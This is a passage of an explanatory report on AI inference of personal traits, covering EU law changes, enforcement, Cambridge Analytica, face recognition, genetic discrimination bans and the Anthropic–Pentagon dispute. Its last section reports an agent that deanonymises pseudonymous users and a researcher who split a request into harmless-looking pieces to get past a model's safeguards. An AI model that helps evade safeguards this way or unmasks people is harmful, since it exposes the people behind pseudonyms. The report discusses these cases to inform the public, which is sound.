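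The changes to the AI Act, which Parliament approved in June 2026, are already law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes them as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. They delay the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate until August 2028. The bans in the table stay in force. Legislators also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or produce child abuse material, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

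The GDPR has not changed yet. The Commission wanted to specify that data is not necessarily personal for one company just because another company could identify the person. That could have exempted some advertisers that know people only by a random number. Companies can personalise content or manipulate people without knowing their names, so the change could have weakened the GDPR's limits on both. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council, which represents national governments, rejected the change. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

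The Council's position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), would still make it easier to train AI on personal data. According to White, it would allow some use of sensitive data for training, with new safeguards. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, objects in *AI* that the text creates "massive loopholes for AI". *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) also concludes that it often makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy. The change would mainly affect training, so a company would still have to follow the GDPR when it used the finished model to infer something about an identifiable person. But it could increase the number of models capable of such inferences.

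Parliament had to agree its own position before negotiations with it could begin, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. On 19 November a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and companies was still urging legislators to change course. Its appeal, LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), argues that the reform would weaken people's rights and create more legal uncertainty instead of simplifying the law.

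### Enforcement and costs

The Grindr case shows that even a successful complaint can take years. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained about Xandr in 2020, and the authority reached its decision more than six years later. Xandr deleted relevant records during the investigation, according to Rijo (2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). The case may not be over, because the company had three weeks to appeal (Chen, 2026, *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*).

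The fine of about €8.6 million was also far below what the GDPR might have permitted. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Rijo reports that the authority used Xandr's own turnover, which made the limit €20 million. If it had used Microsoft's turnover of more than $280 billion a year, the limit would have exceeded $11 billion.

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

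chance of a fine × size of the fine > profit from breaking the rule

If, hypothetically, regulators fined one in ten offenders and the maximum fine were €20 million, the expected fine would be at most €2 million. Breaking the rule would be worthwhile whenever the profit exceeded that amount, although companies also worry about their reputation and about lawsuits. Raising the maximum fine therefore achieves little if regulators rarely catch anyone.

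The AI Act allows larger fines for banned uses, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Its enforcement depends heavily on national authorities, and many countries have been slow to prepare. Gao reports that by March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their main enforcement contact, although the deadline was August 2025. Some of the others may have had a working authority without reporting it.

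The best evidence that privacy law can harm useful services comes from mobile apps. In 2022 the economists Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, halved the number of new ones, and reduced the benefit people get from apps by about a third. They did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained, so their results don't show whether the law did more good than harm.

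A narrow rule can also have broad effects if companies find it easier to withdraw than to comply. Since October 2025, the EU has allowed political advertisers to target people online with personal data only if they collected it from those people and have their explicit consent. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This stopped political microtargeting on their platforms, but also untargeted adverts that the law still allows, including those of small parties and charities that may have few other ways to reach voters.

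## Does the ability to infer lead inevitably to misuse?

Google and Meta's withdrawal from political advertising in the EU shows that a law can end a practice on the largest platforms. A common argument nevertheless holds that no restraint can prevent misuse in the long run:

1. Models can infer traits that people have not disclosed, and doing so keeps getting cheaper.
2. Many companies, governments and individuals can obtain such models.
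3. Some of them would gain from misuse.
4. No restraint holds everywhere and for ever.
5. Misuse is therefore inevitable.

Good evidence supports the first three premises, at least for traits that leave clues in a person's records. The fourth is hard to deny, because a single failure anywhere would make it true. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "inevitable" means.

### Some misuse, widespread misuse and misuse of a given system

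The conclusion could mean that somebody somewhere will misuse such a model, that misuse will be widespread, or that the owner of any given system will eventually misuse it. Suppose that 100 organisations have a model and that each has a 2% chance of misusing it in any year, independently of the others. Then:

chance of at least one misuser = 1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ = 87%

expected number of misusers = 100 × 0.02 = 2

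If a new law halves each organisation's annual chance of misuse from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one misuser falls only to 63%, but the expected number of misusers falls from two to one. Over ten years, the law prevents about ten of the 20 expected cases. Someone who asks only whether misuse will happen would miss this effect, because at least one case in that time is almost certain with or without the law.

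The calculation assumes that organisations act independently, which is doubtful because they operate under the same governments, buy from the same suppliers and react to the same events. Suppose instead that each year has a 10% chance of being bad, perhaps because a new government demands lists of its opponents. In a bad year each organisation has a 20% chance of misusing its model, and in other years none do. Each organisation's average chance is still 2% a year.

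| | At least one misuser in a year | At least one within ten years | Average number of misusers a year | A given organisation within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% each, independent | 87% | Almost 100% | 2 | 18% |
| 1% each, independent | 63% | Almost 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 20% each, in bad years only | 10% | 65% | 2 | 18% |

When the risks are linked, a year without misuse is much more likely, but a bad year has about 20 cases. Links can also reduce risk, for example when a scandal at one company makes its competitors more careful.

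The words "for ever" in the fourth premise also need care. Any fixed yearly chance of misuse, however small, adds up to near certainty over enough years, but the chance may fall. If an organisation has a 20% chance of misusing its model in the first year and the chance halves every year after that, the probability that it ever does so is only about 35%. If the chance falls more slowly, so that in year n it is 20% divided by n, misuse is certain eventually, though the probability is still only about 66% after a century. Real systems also come to an end, and an organisation that deletes its data and model after five years can't misuse them after that.

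Somebody somewhere will misuse inference, and some people already have. To conclude that misuse will be widespread, or that any given system will be misused, one would also need to know how strong the restraints are and whether they improve.

### What theories of technology claim

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a qualified version in a 1967 essay, *Do Machines Make History?* He thought determinism was mainly a problem of a particular period, when societies had unleashed technical change but had only rudimentary means of guiding it. On this view, misuse looks inevitable partly because the institutions that could prevent it are weak.

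In 1984, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue that technologies don't develop along an inevitable path. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many other people thought it dangerous. A low-wheeled design replaced it because of what different groups wanted a bicycle to do. Buyers, regulators and engineers can shape predictive models in the same way. The comparison is limited, because high-wheeled bicycles become harder to get when a shop stops making them, but a company that builds a model to recommend films may also have built most of what somebody needs to infer its users' politics.

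In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner argued that technologies can embody political choices. In his best-known example, he claimed that the planner Robert Moses had bridges over Long Island's parkways built low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black people who relied on public transport, though later scholars have disputed the story. Winner also argued that some technologies require a certain political arrangement, or at least fit it much better than others. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command. Predictive models don't seem to require central control, but a company that keeps every profile on one server lets a government seize them all from one place. If the profiles stay on people's phones, the government has to obtain them one at a time. On Winner's account, the choice of where to store the profiles is political even if the engineers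 were thinking only about cost.

The historian Melvin Kranzberg's first law, from 1986, is often quoted in such debates: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technologies often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different circumstances. One of his examples was the insecticide DDT, which damaged wildlife in rich countries but saved many lives from malaria in India. The law contradicts both the idea that a model is just a tool and the idea that harm is built in.

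David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma supports the fourth premise because it explains why restraints tend to arrive late. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he recommended decisions that are easy to reverse. For personal data, this could mean deleting records after a few months unless there is a reason to keep them.

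The theory closest to the first premise is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) stated for technology in general in *The Future of Humanity*. According to the conjecture, all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide will be obtained unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. Refusing to fund one line of research would then only delay a capability, because general progress would eventually make it easy to develop by another route. The conjecture could be false, for instance if a possible technology is never built. It also has no timescale, and a 30-year delay would matter a great deal to people living during that time.

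Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't establish that misuse is inevitable. Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. That depends on factors such as the order in which technologies arrive, the legal and cultural setting, people's choices and chance. Anyone who argues that misuse is inevitable therefore has to show that these factors cannot prevent it.

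### Cambridge Analytica

The most famous misuse of attribute inference followed soon after the study of Facebook Likes appeared in 2013. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, wanted to estimate American voters' personalities so that campaigns could tailor their messages. According to The New York Times, the firm first approached the Psychometrics Centre at Cambridge University, where researchers had developed the technique. The centre declined, but Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist elsewhere in the university, agreed to help.

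In 2014 Kogan's Facebook app paid people to take a personality test, and about 270,000 people installed it. The app collected their Likes and, without asking, those of their friends. The test answers were used as labels to train a model that could then score the friends' personalities. Facebook later estimated that the app might have obtained data on up to 87 million people.

The British data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), reported in its closing letter to Parliament that Cambridge Analytica and its parent company, SCL Elections, had combined Kogan's data with large amounts of data they bought, mostly about US voters. By one estimate, the purchased data came to over 130 billion data points. The companies built most of their models with off-the-shelf tools, which supports the premise that many organisations can obtain the capability.

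It is much less clear whether Cambridge Analytica's targeting worked. Computer Weekly's *ICO wraps up Cambridge Analytica investigation* reports evidence that the companies' staff were concerned about their leaders' statements. In 2017 The New York Times reported that, in an Oklahoma test for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, more than half the voters the firm identified as Cruz supporters preferred someone else. Executives also conceded that the firm had not used its personality profiles in Donald Trump's campaign. Tailoring also had small average effects in later experiments.

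The ICO also found that Cambridge Analytica was not significantly involved in the Brexit referendum, according to Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO*. Critics thought the inquiry was too narrow. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), by a former member of the parliamentary committee concerned, objects that the letter ignored newer questions, such as a Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting. That allegation is about voter targeting in general, so it could be true even if the personality scores were useless.

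Taking people's data without their knowledge was a misuse whether or not it changed any votes. The case also shows that one refusal can achieve little when somebody else is willing to do the work. Limiting apps' access to data, however, would have made a large difference. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, and existing apps lost this access in 2015. If the rule had applied to Kogan's app, the app would have obtained data on 270,000 people, less than one in 300 of the eventual total. Facebook could easily have made the change years earlier, but few people saw the danger then, which is the problem Collingridge described.

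The penalties came late too. Cambridge Analytica closed in 2018, before the regulator could act against its data practices. The law firm Wiggin notes that Facebook received the largest fine British law then allowed, which was only £500,000. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, told the UK Parliament that another agency had barred the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, from acting as a company director. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over its privacy practices, which gave other companies a stronger reason to avoid a similar scandal.

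### Facebook's face recognition

Companies sometimes give up a capability they already have. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would turn off the system that recognised users in photographs and delete more than a billion people's face templates, the sets of numbers it used to compare faces. It made this decision even though more than a third of its daily users had switched the feature on.

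Facebook shut down its facial recognition system partly because of legal pressure. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric data and lets individuals sue if they don't. Earlier in 2021, a judge had approved a $650 million settlement of such a lawsuit against Facebook. The company cited public concern and unclear regulation as its reasons for stopping. It kept DeepFace, the software behind the feature, so it could rebuild the system later.

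Facebook has partly reversed its decision to stop using face recognition. In October 2024, about three years after that decision, its parent company, Meta, began testing the technology to detect fraudulent adverts that use celebrities' pictures and to help people regain access to their accounts. Meta promised to delete the face data after each comparison. These uses protect people and are much narrower than recognising everyone in every photograph. But in February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its smart glasses, which could let wearers identify people they meet.

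A company that decides not to release a product can delay its arrival, but also leaves the market open to companies with fewer scruples or less to lose. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said that Google had built an app for identifying people by their faces and decided not to release it. Within a decade Clearview AI, a small start-up, had copied billions of photographs from the web, including Facebook, and was selling face searches to the police.

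In a 2022 settlement under the same Illinois statute, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The police can still use it, and other face search engines, such as PimEyes, are open to the public. Face recognition thus supports the claim that somebody will offer a profitable capability, but not that every company will use it in every way it can, since one state's law has reduced the number of users across the country.

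### The ban on genetic discrimination in health insurance

Competition makes it hard for a company to refrain from using predictions that its rivals use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of an insurer's customers carry a gene that raises their medical costs to $14,000 a year, while the others cost $4,000 each. If the insurer charges everyone the same, it has to charge $5,000 to cover its costs. A rival that tests people's genes could offer the low-risk customers $4,000, leaving the first insurer with those who cost $14,000. An insurer that would rather not discriminate may then have to do so to survive.

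A law that applies to every insurer removes this pressure. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and from requiring anyone to take a genetic test. The law counts family medical history as genetic information, so an insurer can't avoid the ban by asking what a customer's mother died of. The first bill was introduced in 1995, but genetic testing was still uncommon when Congress passed the law 13 years later.

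The ban seems to have held for 18 years. Genetic tests have become far cheaper since 2008, and using them to set premiums would be profitable, yet health insurers have not begun to do so. Those who think misuse is inevitable would expect a ban to fail under these conditions. This one is relatively easy to enforce because there are few health insurers, they already answer to regulators, and a discriminatory premium leaves a written record.

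The law is probably only part of the explanation. There were few documented cases of health insurers using genetic tests before 2008, so it may have prevented a practice that insurers did not yet find attractive. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has also prohibited insurers from charging individual customers more because of any illness, which makes the genetic ban's separate effect hard to measure.

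The ban does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, and companies selling these can ask about genetic tests in most states. Florida banned the practice in 2020. Insurers in the same country therefore use the same inference freely in one branch of insurance and almost never in another, which is hard to explain if the capability alone determines how companies behave.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

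A supplier can also try to control how a customer uses its model. The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's language model Claude in 2024. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) objected to surveillance because of what AI can infer from personal data. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and can do so for very large numbers of people. Amodei argued that such surveillance is legal only because the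 law has not caught up with AI, but he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It also argued that the government, not a technology company, should make military decisions. The two sides publicly agreed that mass surveillance was wrong, but disagreed about who should decide what counts as surveillance and whether a promise to obey the law is enough when the law may let agencies buy the data.

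Amodei published the refusal on 26 February 2026. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a company from defence contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and prohibited other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

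The courts reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* quotes her ruling that the government may not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, rejecting the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

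On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government.

The department could still get AI from other companies after the refusal. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the day after Amodei's statement. By 1 May, eight companies had signed agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). A buyer needs only one willing supplier, and if each of nine companies had an independent 90% chance of refusing, all nine would refuse only 39% of the time. But their decisions are not independent. Anthropic says the designation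 has cost it billions of dollars in business, which may discourage others from refusing. On the other hand, dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports.

The dispute may still have improved the terms on which the department gets its models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes", and the original text prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, after several days of public argument, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including by using personal data bought from companies. This ban is close to what Amodei had described. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

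It is uncertain how much the added words protect people. They cover "deliberate" and "intentional" surveillance, but may not cover data on Americans that an agency gathers while looking for someone else. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the government has a history of stretching what is technically legal to cover sweeping surveillance. OpenAI replies that it can check whether the department keeps to the limits, because it provides the model only through the cloud and runs the safety software itself. The Intercept (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check this. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records, obtained by the same outlet, showing that the department had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates".

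Such checks also work only while the supplier controls the safety software. According to DefenseScoop, Emil Michael, a senior official, said the department now has both open-source and proprietary suppliers. If the department runs an open model on its own computers, the developer cannot see what the model does or switch it off.

The dispute shows that one supplier's refusal cannot stop a determined government from obtaining the capability, but none of the accounts establishes whether the department has used Claude or any other model for mass surveillance of Americans.

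### Whether to publish a method of inference

A paper that warns the public that a model can infer a sensitive trait may also teach abusers how to do it. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who had led the Likes study, released a paper on inferring sexual orientation from photographs on an American dating site. With one photograph per person, the model's AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. Human judges who compared these photographs in pairs picked the gay person 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

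Wang and Kosinski wrote that the results disturbed them and that they had thought hard about whether to publish. They decided to do so because they had used widely available software and a simple regression rather than inventing a new tool, and companies and governments were already using similar methods. Keeping quiet would therefore have left the people at risk unaware of a danger that others already understood. Facebook's 2012 patent application for inferring personality from users' messages, filed before the Likes study appeared, gives this some support.

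Two American gay rights organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the research flawed and dangerous. The sample contained only white people, and everyone in it had stated on a dating site which sex they were looking for. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov then surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore glasses, make-up or beards. The answers to a few yes-or-no questions about these predicted orientation nearly as well as the model did. The model may therefore have recognised how people present themselves to potential partners, which would make it much less accurate on a passport photograph of a man who hides his orientation.

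Both criticisms can be right, since wrong predictions also do harm. In Wang and Kosinski's own more realistic example, which used several photographs per man and assumed that 7% of men were gay, only 47 of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay actually were. News reports mostly repeated the higher percentages. A warning that gives precision at a realistic base rate would inform the public better and encourage persecutors less.

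Whether publication does more good than harm depends on how people respond. If a paper leads to 20% more attempts at misuse, the defences it prompts have to prevent at least 17% of the harm for the public to be no worse off:

1.20 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 1

In computer security, publishing a flaw often passes this test because the manufacturer can fix it with an update. Inference has no equivalent fix, because the link between a person's Likes and their politics is a fact about society, but platforms can still limit access to the data. According to a 2016 article in the Swiss *Das Magazin*, Facebook made Likes private by default a few weeks after the study of Likes appeared. This change would have made Likes harder for strangers to collect, but it did not stop Kogan, whose app had access through Facebook's own system.

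To warn the public, Lermen and colleagues outlined how their agent identified pseudonymous users, but they withheld the agent itself, the exact prompts and its tool settings. They also avoided testing it on Hacker News and Reddit users who were actually trying to stay anonymous.

Withholding these details probably delays only people with little technical skill. A competent programmer could build a rough version from the simple outline in the paper. An attacker could also skip removing names, a step the researchers took only to make the test fair. An earlier researcher had to split the task into harmless-looking pieces to get past a model's safeguards, but this team could request it directly. The next generation of models may need even less instruction.

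The warning is more useful to forums and AI companies than to users, who can't withdraw ten years of posts that others have already copied. A forum can limit bulk downloads, and an AI company can train its models to refuse requests to identify the people behind pseudonyms. Lermen and colleagues call for platforms to reconsider their policies on pseudonymous posts, though they acknowledge that the text which exposes people also makes online communities valuable.
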